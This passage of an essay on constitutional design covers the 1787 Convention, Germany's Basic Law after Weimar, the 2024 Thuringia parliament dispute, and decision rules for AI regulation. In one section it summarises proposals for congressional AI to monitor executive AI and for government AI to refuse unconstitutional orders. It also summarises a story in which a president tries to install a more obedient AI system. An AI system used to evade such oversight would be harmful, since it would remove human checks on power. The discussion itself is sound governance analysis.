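Madison's favorite remedy was a federal veto over every state law. Ward quotes him telling George Washington that it was "absolutely necessary". The Convention rejected it and instead made federal law supreme in the courts. Years later, Madison conceded that the delegates had been right, because no national body could have reviewed so many laws from so many states.

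Amending the Articles of Confederation required the approval of all thirteen state legislatures. Rhode Island alone blocked a federal import duty in 1782, and New York later blocked a second attempt. The Convention let the new Constitution take effect once nine states had ratified it, and let three quarters of the states approve later amendments. The nine-state rule breached the Articles, much like the breaches Madison had noted among the Dutch, but it was necessary because Rhode Island sent no delegates to Philadelphia and did not ratify until 1790, when the new government had been running for more than a year.

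Madison relied mostly on the country's size to guard against majority faction. He argued the reverse of Montesquieu's accepted view that a republic could last only if it was small, which Gutzman (2013) explains in *Vices of the Political System of the United States by James Madison*. Madison reasoned, first in the *Vices* and then in *Federalist* 10 and 51, that people in a large country have more varied interests, so fewer of them share a motive to oppress the rest, and those who do have more trouble finding one another and acting together.

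That argument depended partly on slow communication. *A Madisonian Constitution for All*, by Gerhardt, Rosen and colleagues, lists the speed at which information now spreads among the changes that have undermined it. The argument also did little about majorities inside a single state, which had alarmed Madison in the first place. The Constitution banned a few of their abuses, such as paper money, but left most state laws alone. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified only in 1868, forbade states to deny people the equal protection of the laws.

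In the July 20 debate on impeachment, Madison said that a president might lose his capacity, use the office to enrich himself, or sell out to a foreign power. Because one person would hold the office, he said, any of these could be fatal to the republic. Gouverneur Morris, who had opposed impeachment, changed his mind during the debate and later recalled that Louis XIV had bribed Charles II of England. In September, George Mason proposed "maladministration" as a ground for removal. Madison objected that the word was so vague that it would let the Senate dismiss a president at will, so Mason offered "high crimes and misdemeanors" instead. Conviction requires two thirds of the Senate. The Senate tried three presidents between 1868 and 2021 and convicted none, and in most of those trials senators voted largely by party.

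The delegates took up the last failure two days before the Convention ended. The draft let only Congress propose amendments, even when the states had asked for them. Mason pointed out that if Congress became oppressive, the people would never get the amendments they needed. The delegates agreed that Congress must call a convention whenever two thirds of the states apply for one. Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* 85 that Congress would have no choice. Madison had worried that nobody had said how such a convention would be composed or what its quorum would be. Those questions are still unsettled because the states have never managed to call one. But the threat of a convention may have helped bring about the direct election of senators, since many states had applied for one on that subject by the time Congress proposed the amendment in 1912.

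### What the drafters missed or left open

The drafters expected presidential electors to use their own judgment. Each elector voted for two people without saying which should be president, and the runner-up became vice president. Organized parties broke this arrangement within four elections. Gerhardt and colleagues recount that by 1791 Madison had joined Jefferson in founding one of them. In 1800 all 73 of that party's electors voted for both Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, producing a tie.

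The Constitution sent tied presidential elections to the House of Representatives. Its drafters had imagined a tie happening by chance between two admired men. When the 1800 election ended in a tie, congressmen from the defeated party helped choose between two of their opponents, and the House needed 36 ballots to decide. The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, made electors vote separately for president and vice president.

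One delegate did notice the gap on presidential disability. On August 27 the Convention considered a clause naming a substitute if the president died, resigned or became disabled. John Dickinson of Delaware called it too vague, and asked how far the word "disability" extended and who would judge it. The delegates postponed the clause. Madison's notes record no answer to his questions, and the final text contained none.

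For 180 years, the country had no procedure for deciding whether a president was unable to serve. In 1881 James Garfield lay dying from a gunshot wound for eleven weeks, and nobody took over his duties. Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919 and stayed in office for another seventeen months. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet may declare the president unable to serve. If the president disagrees, Congress decides, and a two-thirds vote of both houses is needed to keep the president from resuming power. The amendment settles Dickinson's second question, who decides, but not his first, because it does not define inability.

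The example agency has the same gap. If its director falls into a coma, the post is not vacant, and the head of government cannot dismiss the director, who has committed neither misconduct nor neglect. A rule that a deputy takes over if the director is "unable to serve" would not be enough. The designers also have to name who decides whether the director is unable, and it should not be the deputy alone, because the deputy would gain the job.

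The drafters knew that states might try to leave the union. In the *Vices*, Madison had warned that if the union was only a league, one member's breach might entitle the others to dissolve it. According to CSAC, a University of Wisconsin center that publishes documents on the Constitution's history, Benjamin Rush of Pennsylvania reported in October 1786 that some leading men had secretly proposed splitting the country into three confederacies. Yet the Constitution did not say whether a state could leave. In July 1788, when New York considered ratifying with a right to withdraw, Madison wrote to Hamilton that ratification had to be complete and permanent. He may have been right, but he wrote this in a private letter, and the Constitution did not include it. Eleven states announced in 1860 and 1861 that they were leaving, and the war that decided the question killed more than 600,000 soldiers.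 The Supreme Court ruled secession void in 1869, four years after the war ended.

The Convention compromised on slavery, the cause of that war. Madison wrote in the *Vices* that where slavery existed, the theory of majority rule became "still more fallacious". He told the Convention in June that the deepest division among the states was between those that depended on slavery and those that did not. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia warned that their states would reject a constitution that ended the slave trade. The Convention therefore protected the trade until 1808, barred any amendment to that protection before then, and counted three fifths of enslaved people when dividing seats in the House, which gave slaveholders extra power. Madison objected that twenty more years of the trade would do all the harm anyone feared from it. The number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000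 in the 1790 census to nearly four million in the 1860 census. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, which the war had made possible.

The drafters failed to foresee only the party system, though Madison had written at length about factions. They knew about the other gaps and left them open, so a longer list of possible failures would have helped them little. They may have left the gap Dickinson raised because everyone was tired, and they left the one on slavery because closing it might have lost them the union.

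### Foresight or repair

People have drawn opposite lessons from this record. Hamilton opened *The Federalist* by asking whether societies could create good government through "reflection and choice" or must always depend on "accident and force". Admirers have treated the Constitution as proof that reflection and choice can succeed. In 1878 the British statesman William Gladstone called it the most wonderful work ever produced at one time by the human mind. The admirers' best evidence is the power to tax. Madison had identified a specific fault, the Convention replaced the provision responsible, and the fault did not return.

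Skeptics credit politics, practice and later repair more than the drafters' planning. The political scientist John Roche argued in 1961 that the delegates were working politicians who improvised under pressure, and that later generations read a grand theory into their compromises, including the Electoral College. The legal scholar David Strauss argues in *The Living Constitution* (2010) that American constitutional law has developed mostly through precedent, much as the common law did, and less through changes to the text. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued more generally that institutions that work contain knowledge built up through long trial and error, and that no designer could gather it all beforehand.

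The drafters themselves held something like this second view. In the last *Federalist* essay, Hamilton quoted David Hume's opinion that no genius could balance a large society by reason alone, and that experience would have to correct the mistakes of the first attempt. Madison expected practice to settle what unclear laws meant. He had thought the first national bank unconstitutional, but as president he signed the charter of the second. He later explained that twenty years of general acceptance had made such a bank legitimate, according to Gerhardt and colleagues.

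Careful study alone was not enough to make a constitution last. The drafters of France's 1791 constitution were also educated and had thought hard about government, but their constitution lasted less than a year.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the original design determined which repairs were possible. The amendment rule worked well for correcting mistakes that no powerful group wanted to keep. The states ratified the amendment that fixed the electoral system within about six months of Congress passing it, whereas the Dutch had failed four times to abolish their unanimity rule. But the same amendment rule gave slaveholding states a secure veto, since they made up 15 of the 33 states in 1860 and nine were enough to block any amendment.

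### 1787 as a model for governing AI

Writers on AI have used the precedent as a model for the contents of a constitution and for how to call a convention.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) adopts the 1787 drafters' principle that checks must hold even when voters elect a monster. Fisher mainly argues that the written checks have always relied on unwritten ones. An order to persecute an opponent has to pass through many people, some of whom will refuse, resign or tell a reporter. If AI systems did the work of the police and the army, a president could give the order to software that obeys. Madison might have agreed that written checks rely on unwritten ones, since he told Virginia's ratifying convention that "no theoretical checks" could make a people without virtue secure.

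Fisher models these remedies on the separation of powers, which other writers would also apply inside AI companies. Congress would have as much computing power as the executive and would use its own AI to review every instruction officials gave their AI. The law would require government AI to refuse unconstitutional orders. Fisher tests these ideas in a short story set in 2030, in which a president tries to have a rival prosecuted on evidence forged by North Korea's AI. Congress's AI notices, and the president then tries to install a more obedient system during a cyberattack, but citizens who have pooled their computing power discover that it is a fraud.

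The story is a useful exercise because the villain adapts. But it assumes away the problem the original drafters didn't anticipate, since Fisher makes both Republicans and Democrats detest the president. A more popular president might have allies on the committee that receives the warning, and they could vote to ignore it.

The book's views on repair are also in tension. Fisher wants designers to try things and correct them quickly, but warns that with AI "there may not be a chance to iterate." The American precedent offers little reassurance here, because much of the Constitution's success came from corrections, some of them very late.

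Guerreschi's *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* focuses more on procedure. In 1786, delegates from only five states met in Annapolis to discuss trade, decided their task was too narrow, and called for the convention that met in Philadelphia. Guerreschi hoped that a summit in Geneva in June 2024, or its second edition, would lead to a similar convention for AI. Five to seven varied countries would start the process, dozens more would join, and together they would call an assembly to write a global charter.

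The comparison shows how a small meeting can lead to a large one. But Guerreschi says nine state legislatures approved the Constitution, when specially elected conventions did. The difference matters because Madison had listed the lack of popular ratification among the vices of the Articles, and a charter approved only by governments would have the same defect. Also, unlike countries, which have no common government to repair, the thirteen states shared a Congress and a recent war, and several years of failure had persuaded most of them that they needed something stronger.

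The number of parties would also make a convention on AI difficult. Twelve states sent delegates to Philadelphia, and any nine states could adopt the Constitution without the rest. Nearly two hundred countries might claim a seat at an AI convention, along with the companies that control the technology, which have no equivalent in 1787. Even a large majority could achieve little without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

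Speed is even harder to deal with. Fisher calculates that if AI made society move ten times faster, a four-year presidential term would be like forty years today. Checks that depend on the next election or a court case would then come very late.

The delegates in Philadelphia also had the advantage that the states changed little during the convention, which lasted just under four months. AI models can change a great deal in a few weeks, as the experts surveyed in the spring of 2026 found. A convention on AI could easily finish with definitions that no longer fit the models in use. Its drafters would do better to settle who decides and how to change the rules, and to leave the technical definitions to a body that can revise them quickly. The Twenty-fifth Amendment similarly specifies who decides whether a president is unable to serve, without defining inability.

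## How Germany redesigned its constitution after Weimar

The 61 men and four women who wrote West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, in 1948 and 1949 had lived through the failure of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, which lasted from 1919 to 1933. They wrote mainly with that failure in mind. According to Kommers's *The Basic Law* (2000), they wanted to close the loopholes that they believed had helped Hitler to power.

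### How the Weimar system failed

Weimar's voters elected a president for seven years, and the constitution gave that president three powers that proved dangerous in combination. The president could dissolve the parliament (the Reichstag) and could appoint and dismiss the chancellor. Under Article 48, if public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could also take whatever measures were needed to restore them, use the army, and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. As a check, the president had to report every measure to the Reichstag at once and withdraw it if the Reichstag demanded.

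Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 decrees to stabilize the republic in its early crises (Dreier 2019, *Die Weimarer Reichsverfassung*). His successor, Paul von Hindenburg, used them to replace parliament. Only the Reichstag could cancel a decree, and this check was weak because the president could dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget plans, so Hindenburg enacted them by decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued the decree again. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107, and the Social Democrats, afraid of another election, stopped voting to cancel decrees. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees.

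The Reichstag could also dismiss a chancellor without agreeing on a replacement. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and the Communists, who could never have governed together, held 319 of the 608 seats. On September 12 the Reichstag voted 512 to 42 against Chancellor Franz von Papen. Papen had brought an order from Hindenburg dissolving the Reichstag, but the Nazi Hermann Göring, who was presiding, ignored it until the vote was over. The government treated the dissolution as valid and the vote as void, so Papen stayed in office.

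Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on January 30, 1933. On February 28, the day after a fire at the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended all seven rights the article allowed the president to suspend. The police used the decree to arrest Communist members of the Reichstag, and it stayed in force until 1945.

The Enabling Act followed on March 23. It let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. Passing it required two thirds of the members to be present and two thirds of those present to vote in favor. The Social Democrats might have blocked it by staying away, so the majority first changed the Reichstag's rules to count members who were absent without an excuse as present. With Nazi stormtroopers in the hall, the Reichstag passed the act by 444 votes to 94. Those 444 votes were just over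 two thirds of all 647 seats, so the arrests alone did not decide the result. The act protected the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states, but the government abolished it less than a year later.

### What the Basic Law changed

Article 67 of the Basic Law, known as the constructive vote of no confidence, addresses majorities that can agree to remove a chancellor but not on a replacement. The new parliament, the Bundestag, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with the votes of a majority of all its members, and the president must then appoint the person elected. At least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote. Had this rule applied in 1932, the Nazis and Communists could not have removed Papen by themselves without agreeing on a successor.

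The Bundestag also cannot dissolve itself. An early election usually requires the chancellor to ask for a vote of confidence and lose it. The president may then dissolve the Bundestag at the chancellor's request. Kommers describes how Willy Brandt and Helmut Kohl got around this restriction by deliberately losing confidence votes to bring about the early elections of 1972 and 1983, which they expected to win and did.

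The drafters made the president a mostly ceremonial figure. Members of the federal parliament and delegates from the states elect the president for five years, and the president cannot rule by decree or dismiss a chancellor at will. Dreier warns against praising this simply as a reduction in power, because someone has to exercise the powers a president loses. Most of those powers went to the chancellor. The drafters bet that a strong chancellor who depended on parliament would be safer than a strong president who did not.

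Article 79 of the Basic Law makes another Enabling Act much harder to pass. Weimar's parliaments had often used two-thirds majorities to pass laws that contradicted the constitution without changing its text. An amendment must now change the text openly and needs two thirds of both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. Under Article 79(3), no majority can pass an amendment that abolishes the division of the country into states, the states' part in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy, the separation of powers and the rule of law. Making a rule harder to change than ordinary law is called entrenchment, and its strongest form, used here, makes the rule impossible to amend. Kommers notes how odd it was to put an eternal clause in a document that its drafters meant to be provisional. Article 146 still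 allows the German people to replace the whole Basic Law with a new constitution.

Article 21 of the Basic Law declares unconstitutional any party that, through its aims or its supporters' behavior, seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. A party ban is also an obvious tool for an authoritarian government, so the drafters kept the decision away from politicians. Only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal government can request a ban, and only the new Federal Constitutional Court can impose one.

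### The emergency rules of 1968

The Basic Law of 1949 contained nothing like Article 48. According to Dreier, this was because the Allied occupying powers, not German officials, would have dealt with an emergency. In 1968 a coalition of the two largest political groups added emergency rules to the Basic Law, despite violent protests by people who feared the rules would enable dictatorship.

Article 48 had let the president alone act on a vague condition. The 1968 rules for a "state of defense" are long and specific. They apply when the country is under armed attack or faces an imminent one. The government must apply for the declaration, the Bundestag must approve it by two thirds of the votes cast and at least a majority of all members, and the Bundesrat must consent.

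If the Bundestag cannot meet, a Joint Committee of 32 of its members and 16 members of the Bundesrat takes its place. The Bundestag members on it may not be government ministers. The committee can pass laws but cannot amend the Basic Law. If an attack has begun and none of these bodies can decide, the state of defense counts as declared from the moment of the attack.

The government also cannot use the emergency to get rid of opponents. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defense, and the Constitutional Court keeps its powers. The Bundestag can end the state of defense at any time with the Bundesrat's consent. The 1968 amendments also added to Article 20 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) a right for all Germans to resist anyone trying to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. This right can hardly work as a legal safeguard,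 since people would need it only after the courts had stopped functioning.

### Whether the safeguards worked

In the March 2025 interview *A Fragile Constitution?* (Kipp, 2025), Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, said that most of the precautions against another Weimar had never had to stop a change of system.

| Failure in Weimar | Answer in the Basic Law | Use by March 2025 |
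|---|---|---|
| Parliament could dismiss a chancellor without choosing another | The constructive vote of no confidence | Two attempts: one failed in 1972, and one replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl in 1982 |
| A two-thirds majority gave the cabinet power to make law | The unchangeable core | The Constitutional Court had never struck down an amendment for violating it |
| A party used elections to end democracy | Party bans | Two bans, in 1952 and 1956 |
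| A president ruled by decree | A weak president and, from 1968, detailed emergency rules | Nobody had declared a state of defense |

The safeguards may have discouraged people from trying to undermine German democracy, or nobody may have been strong enough to try. We can't tell which from the German record, because the same decades brought peace and growing prosperity. Kommers concedes that nobody can measure the Basic Law's influence exactly, though he thinks it would be foolhardy to deny that it had any.

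Some scholars doubt that the text of the Weimar constitution was the main problem. Dreier points out that the Reichstag dismissed a chancellor only twice, and that this did not cause the republic's collapse. He also rejects the common complaint that too many small parties made the country ungovernable. In all eight elections the six largest parties won at least 80 percent of the seats, so they could have formed stable governments if they had been willing to compromise. The rule that now keeps parties with less than five percent of the vote out of the Bundestag would not have kept out the Nazis or the Communists.

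Dreier is persuasive about the small parties but less so about the president. He acknowledges that Weimar's parties could avoid responsibility more easily than today's parties can, by tolerating a government they did not join. Hindenburg's decrees made that possible, because the country had a budget whether or not the parties agreed on one. Bad rules made it easier for politicians to give up on governing, though they probably did not destroy the republic on their own.

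Hungary, like Germany, adopted the constructive vote of no confidence. It did so in 1990, and every parliament over the next twenty years served its full term. Then in 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats with about 53 percent of the vote, and a year later it replaced the constitution. The constructive vote could not prevent this because it protects governments from unstable parliaments and does not limit a government that is too strong.

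Preparing only for the last failure can leave institutions exposed to a different one. The Basic Law's drafters had seen small parties paralyze parliament and a president rule without it, so they strengthened the chancellor and kept small parties out. They paid less attention to the risk that a large party might use the ordinary rules to take over institutions. For example, the electoral system is mostly set by ordinary law. Grimm wants it in the constitution so that a populist majority cannot rewrite it in its own favor.

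Party bans have a similar weakness, because a party can be banned only once it is strong, when a ban affects many more voters. In 2017 the Constitutional Court refused to ban a small neo-Nazi party because the party had no realistic chance of achieving its aims. Grimm hesitated to recommend banning the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which won 20 percent of the vote in February 2025, because a ban would prevent so many people, especially in the east, from voting for the party they preferred.

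### The Thuringia Project

In 1930 Thuringia, in eastern Germany, became the first German state with a Nazi minister, Wilhelm Frick, who recommended antisemitic prayers for schools. Weimar's constitutional court ruled against the prayers that July, which Dreier cites as evidence that the republic had a working court. Less than three years later, Frick became Hitler's interior minister.

In the summer of 2023, Thuringia was again the place where people worried most about an extremist party winning office. The AfD led the polls there, and one of its politicians had just become the party's first head of a district administration. Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website founded by the writer and lawyer Max Steinbeis, raised money from the public to study what the party could do with state power. The team grew to six employees and three volunteers.

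By March 2024 they had held more than 130 conversations with judges, local officials, teachers, journalists, academics and others, according to Verfassungsblog's *Half Time* (2024). They asked "what if" questions, built scenarios from the answers, and compared the law on paper with what people did in practice. They also read state treaties, organization charts and regulations that nobody had thought about for years, and studied how governments in Poland and Hungary had weakened their courts. Then they went back to experts to check whether the scenarios were legally and politically plausible.

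In Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Resilience of democracy* (2025), Steinbeis summed up the question about institutions as "What can they be misused for?" He said lawyers do not normally think this way, but the weak points are often fairly obvious to anyone who does. The Thuringia team always imagined a capable opponent who used lawful powers for the wrong purpose, whereas participants in a premortem may imagine any cause of failure, including bad luck.

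One of the weak points was the speaker of the state parliament, normally a low-profile and neutral post. The largest party had the right to nominate the speaker. In December 2023, Verfassungsblog's *Why the AfD Takeover Could Begin Much Sooner Than Many Realize* explained that an AfD speaker could replace the head of the parliament's administration without giving a reason, delay new laws by refusing to sign them, and decide whether a disputed vote had elected the head of the state government. Parliament needed a two-thirds majority to dismiss a speaker, and polls suggested that the AfD might win enough seats to block a dismissal.

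In April 2024, five months before the state election, Beck, Jaschinski and colleagues (2024), in *Rechtsstaatliche Resilienz in Thüringen stärken*, made seven recommendations, most of them with draft wording:

1. Protect the state constitutional court from a party that blocks the election of new judges.
2. Require parliament's consent before the head of government can cancel a treaty between states, such as those that support public broadcasting.
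3. Let every party group nominate a speaker if the largest group's candidate fails, and hold a runoff if nobody wins a majority.
4. Give the state's agency for civic education a basis in statute, because the government could dissolve it with a signature.
5. Stop the government from replacing the chiefs of the police and domestic intelligence without giving a reason, and stop the speaker from doing the same to parliament's chief administrator.
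6. Forbid the government to hold non-binding referendums, which Orbán had used as campaign tools.
7. Elect the head of government by open vote, and settle whether a lone candidate in the third ballot can win with more votes against than for.

The first recommendation addresses deadlocks over judicial appointments, which either side could exploit. Thuringia's parliament elects constitutional judges by a two-thirds majority so that no one side can choose them all, but this lets a party with more than a third of the seats block every appointment. If the threshold simply fell after a long deadlock, a majority could cause the deadlock on purpose and then appoint its own people. Beck and colleagues therefore proposed that after twelve months parliament could elect a judge by a majority of its members, but only from candidates nominated by the court. Neither the majority nor the minority would then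 gain much from waiting.

The example agency needs a similar rule for its director, whom the legislature must confirm. If the post stays vacant for six months, legislators could choose by simple majority from names proposed by an independent panel of scientists and judges. Designers should also consider how minor offices could be misused. For example, a committee chair whose only role is to schedule confirmation hearings could keep the agency without a director by never scheduling one.

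### Why parliament left its rules alone

The recommendation on the speaker was among the easiest to carry out, because it only required changing parliament's own rules. The Green Party had also proposed that the longest-serving member, rather than the oldest, chair the first session of a new parliament. The oldest member did so by tradition, so a party could win the chair by nominating very old candidates. Schleswig-Holstein had made the change the Greens wanted in 1992, and the Bundestag in 2017, according to Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Der Alterspräsident des Landtags* (2024).

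Thuringia's government, a minority coalition of three left-leaning parties, needed outside support to pass anything, and the center-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU) would not give it. In Verfassungsblog's *The Drama of Democracy* (2024), Steinbeis inferred that the CDU probably still hoped to become the largest party, which would have given it the right to nominate the speaker, and that it was reluctant to work with the governing parties, least of all against the AfD. The CDU did support a committee resolution on how to interpret the nomination rule, but the resolution did not bind the next parliament or whoever chaired its first session.

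A bill before the Thüringer Landtag, the *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung des Thüringer Verfassungsgerichtshofsgesetzes*, also proposed letting the state constitutional court decide in advance how to interpret the rules for electing a speaker or head of government. In a comment on the bill that August, Verfassungsblog (2024) observed that everyone involved knew a disputed third ballot for head of government could end in a lawsuit. An advance ruling is attractive because judges can take their time and the ruling would not remove anyone from office.

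### The opening session

The AfD came first in the election of September 1, 2024, with almost 33 percent of the vote. Its member Jürgen Treutler, aged 73, was the oldest person in the new parliament and would chair the first session. Days before that session, the CDU and a smaller party, BSW, proposed opening nominations for speaker to everyone before the election for the post began.

On September 20, Steinbeis described how Treutler could stop them. Treutler could refuse to hold a vote on the rules, claiming that parliament could not decide anything until it had a speaker. The claim would be wrong, but only Treutler, as chair, could suspend the session to wait for a court, or declare that too few members were left if some walked out to make a vote impossible. Steinbeis predicted that the AfD would turn the session into an ugly spectacle to show that democracy did not work.

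Six days later, Treutler refused to call the roll, confirm a quorum or put the agenda to a vote. The CDU went to the state constitutional court, and the session adjourned until Saturday. On Friday, September 27, the court ruled that the refusal was unconstitutional and ordered Treutler to do what the members had asked. The court reasoned that the chair of a first session holds the post by age, not election, and so may not interpret the rules or reject members' motions. On Saturday the members elected the CDU's Thadäus König as speaker with 54 of 88 votes, as DW reported.

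The forecast was good. The team had identified an obscure office months in advance, and Steinbeis had described the main maneuver almost exactly. But this tested only one of many scenarios, and some others may never happen. The outcome also depended on Treutler, who could have kept the session going while the judges deliberated, or ignored their order. Steinbeis later said that the AfD reacted to the ruling by calling the court politically biased and corrupt, so even the defeat was of some use to the party.

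The same election made the team's first recommendation harder to carry out. The AfD now held more than a third of the seats, enough to block the appointment of new constitutional judges and any constitutional amendment, including one to break the deadlock. Parliament could still fix its own rules by a simple majority, even at the last minute.

Other states have taken the warning more seriously. *Verfassungsnovelle* (Heising, September 2026) reported that the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia planned to change its rule on the oldest member and make the state's constitutional court more independent. Its party groups described the changes as a precaution.

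But better rules do not protect an office from someone who wins it fairly. In 2016 Saxony-Anhalt adopted a rule that the longest-serving member of its parliament chairs the first session. In September 2026 the AfD won 39 of the 83 seats, BSW five and the other parties 39, according to Richter (2026), in *Alle da?*. The following month the AfD gained the office of speaker for the first time in any German state. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Gesichert rechtsextrem* (2026) had predicted that BSW would help it. Beck and colleagues had acknowledged in 2024 that only the members, not the law, could prevent this. Friedrich and Richter (2026), in *Autoritäre Stellschrauben*, argue that a speaker alone cannot make a parliament authoritarian but can help it gradually become so by abusing the office.

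### Protecting the Constitutional Court

In 2024, the federal parliament acted in time on a similar warning by writing protections for the Federal Constitutional Court into the constitution. Until then, much of the court's independence had rested on an ordinary statute, so a simple majority in the Bundestag could have added judges or shortened their terms. Poland's government had begun undermining its own constitutional court in much the same way after winning the 2015 election.

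On December 19, 2024, the Bundestag voted 600 to 69 to move the main rules on the Federal Constitutional Court into the Basic Law, and the Bundesrat agreed the next day. The constitution now gives the court 16 judges in two panels, each serving a single 12-year term. Judges whose terms have ended stay until their successors are appointed. If either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat fails to elect a judge in time, a statute can let the other chamber elect one. Changing these rules requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

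The amendment left out the rule that judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected. As Grimm points out, a simple majority in the Bundestag can therefore still abolish that rule and fill vacancies with loyal judges, though Steinbeis has said that a simple majority can no longer manipulate the court's composition. The amendment does stop a government from creating vacancies or extra seats, so capturing the court would take years. Grimm had publicly called for including the two-thirds rule, and he thinks the other protections will be ineffective without it.

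The timing was fortunate because the election of February 2025 left the parties of the center without the two-thirds majority they needed to amend the Basic Law by themselves. Once the new Bundestag met on March 25, they would have needed votes from the AfD or the Left Party to pass the amendment.

The CDU supported this amendment while leading the national polls, so a party that expects to win does not always resist limits on its own power. The national party may have acted differently from the CDU in Thuringia because it gave up little. It had no apparent plan to pack the court, and Poland had shown what might happen if another party did. The Thuringian CDU would have given up a right that it hoped to use within months. Whether a known flaw gets fixed depends on what the people with the votes expect to lose.

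The designers of the example agency will face the same problem if they wait. A party that expects to win the next election also expects to nominate the agency's director, and will see little reason to limit that power. The designers could propose that a new limit take effect only after the next two elections, when nobody can predict whom it will hurt. That might win the limit more votes, but it would leave the gap open in the meantime, and Treutler needed only one election to use the gap in Thuringia. It would be safer to put the limit in the agency's first statute, before there is a director to nominate.

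## Choosing what to prepare when probabilities are unknown

No legislature would pay to prepare for every failure on a long list. The usual way to choose is to rank the failures by likelihood and harm, then spend the most on those at the top. The British government planned for pandemics this way, and although its ranking was reasonable, it prepared for a different pandemic from the one that occurred.

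### Britain's influenza plan

British officials described each national risk with a single "reasonable worst-case scenario". Two of these scenarios covered infectious diseases. In the 2019 versions, officials assumed that an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and that any other new disease would kill 200, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024). They based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which never became a pandemic. They had no scenario for a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza. COVID-19 was such a pandemic, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, according to the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026).

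Experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest threat, and the Inquiry agrees that it still is. The mistake was to assume that preparing for the top scenario would cover all the others. The influenza planners assumed widespread illness and planned to cope with it, so the country had no system it could quickly expand to test people, trace contacts and isolate the infected. Hallett (2024), the Inquiry's chair, recalls in *Module 1 report* that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. The government virtually abandoned its influenza strategy as soon as the new virus arrived.

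Katharine Hammond, who ran the office responsible for the risk assessments, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. That is a fair objection to writing a separate plan for each disease, but a weaker one to building response capabilities such as contact tracing, which would help against many diseases. The government's 2026 strategy takes this approach, calling for equipment, skilled people and infrastructure that can adapt to different pathogens, and for preparation against five routes of transmission.

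The British method has another problem when applied to AI. The 2019 assessment left out any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next one to two years. Officials can't tell whether an AI disaster meets that threshold if nothing like it has happened before.

### Two rules that need no probabilities

Suppose a legislature can wait, build government capacity, or adopt strict licensing at once. Building capacity means hiring testers and collecting information while leaving companies mostly free for now. Under strict licensing, nobody may train or release a frontier model without approval. The table gives an invented total loss for each choice in three possible futures, combining the harm AI does, the benefits people miss because of regulation, and the money spent.

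| Choice | Slow progress | Fast progress with warning | Fast progress without warning | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Build government capacity | 5 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Strict licensing now | 45 | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The most cautious rule is to choose the option with the lowest worst-case cost. That is licensing, which never costs more than 45. But this rule is based only on each option's worst case. If progress turns out to be slow, the country will have paid 45 to hold back harmless products when it could have paid 5.

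A second rule uses regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. In the last future, the best choice is licensing, which costs 30. Building capacity costs 70, so its regret there is 40.

| Choice | Slow progress | Fast progress with warning | Fast progress without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Build government capacity | 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
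| Strict licensing now | 45 | 5 | 0 | 45 |

The legislature now picks capacity, whose largest regret is the smallest of the three, but the margin is thin. If the figure for capacity in the last future were 80 instead of 70, its largest regret would be 50 and licensing would win. The two choices tie at 75. The decision therefore depends on how much government capacity would help if danger arrived without warning, so a legislature could usefully spend time on that question.

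Under the regret rule, removing an option that nobody wants can also change how the remaining options rank. Suppose everyone agrees that waiting is unacceptable and removes it. The lowest available cost under slow progress rises from 0 to 5, the largest regret for licensing falls to 40, and licensing ties with capacity, which had been ahead. A committee chair could manipulate the result by adding or removing options before the vote.

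Both rules can give too much weight to a far-fetched future. Someone still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which takes a rough judgment of probability. A legislator willing to judge probabilities a little more precisely can compare average costs. Compared with licensing, capacity saves 40 if progress is slow and 5 if it is fast with warning, but costs 40 more if it is fast without warning. Licensing is cheaper on average only if the chance of fast progress without warning exceeds the chance of slow progress plus one eighth of the chance of fast progress with warning. Two forecasters whose dates for AGI differ by decades might still agree on whether this condition holds.

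### Finding where a plan fails

Real decisions involve more than three futures. Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND, uses computers to examine thousands of them. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. It works roughly as follows:

1. The people involved agree on what they want, what they could do, what they cannot control, and a model of how these affect one another.
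2. Analysts take one proposed plan and run it through the model many times, each time with different assumptions about what nobody can control.
3. They collect the runs in which the plan missed its goals and look for the conditions those runs have in common.
4. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, and check what the change costs in other futures.
5. They repeat the process until people can accept the failures that remain.

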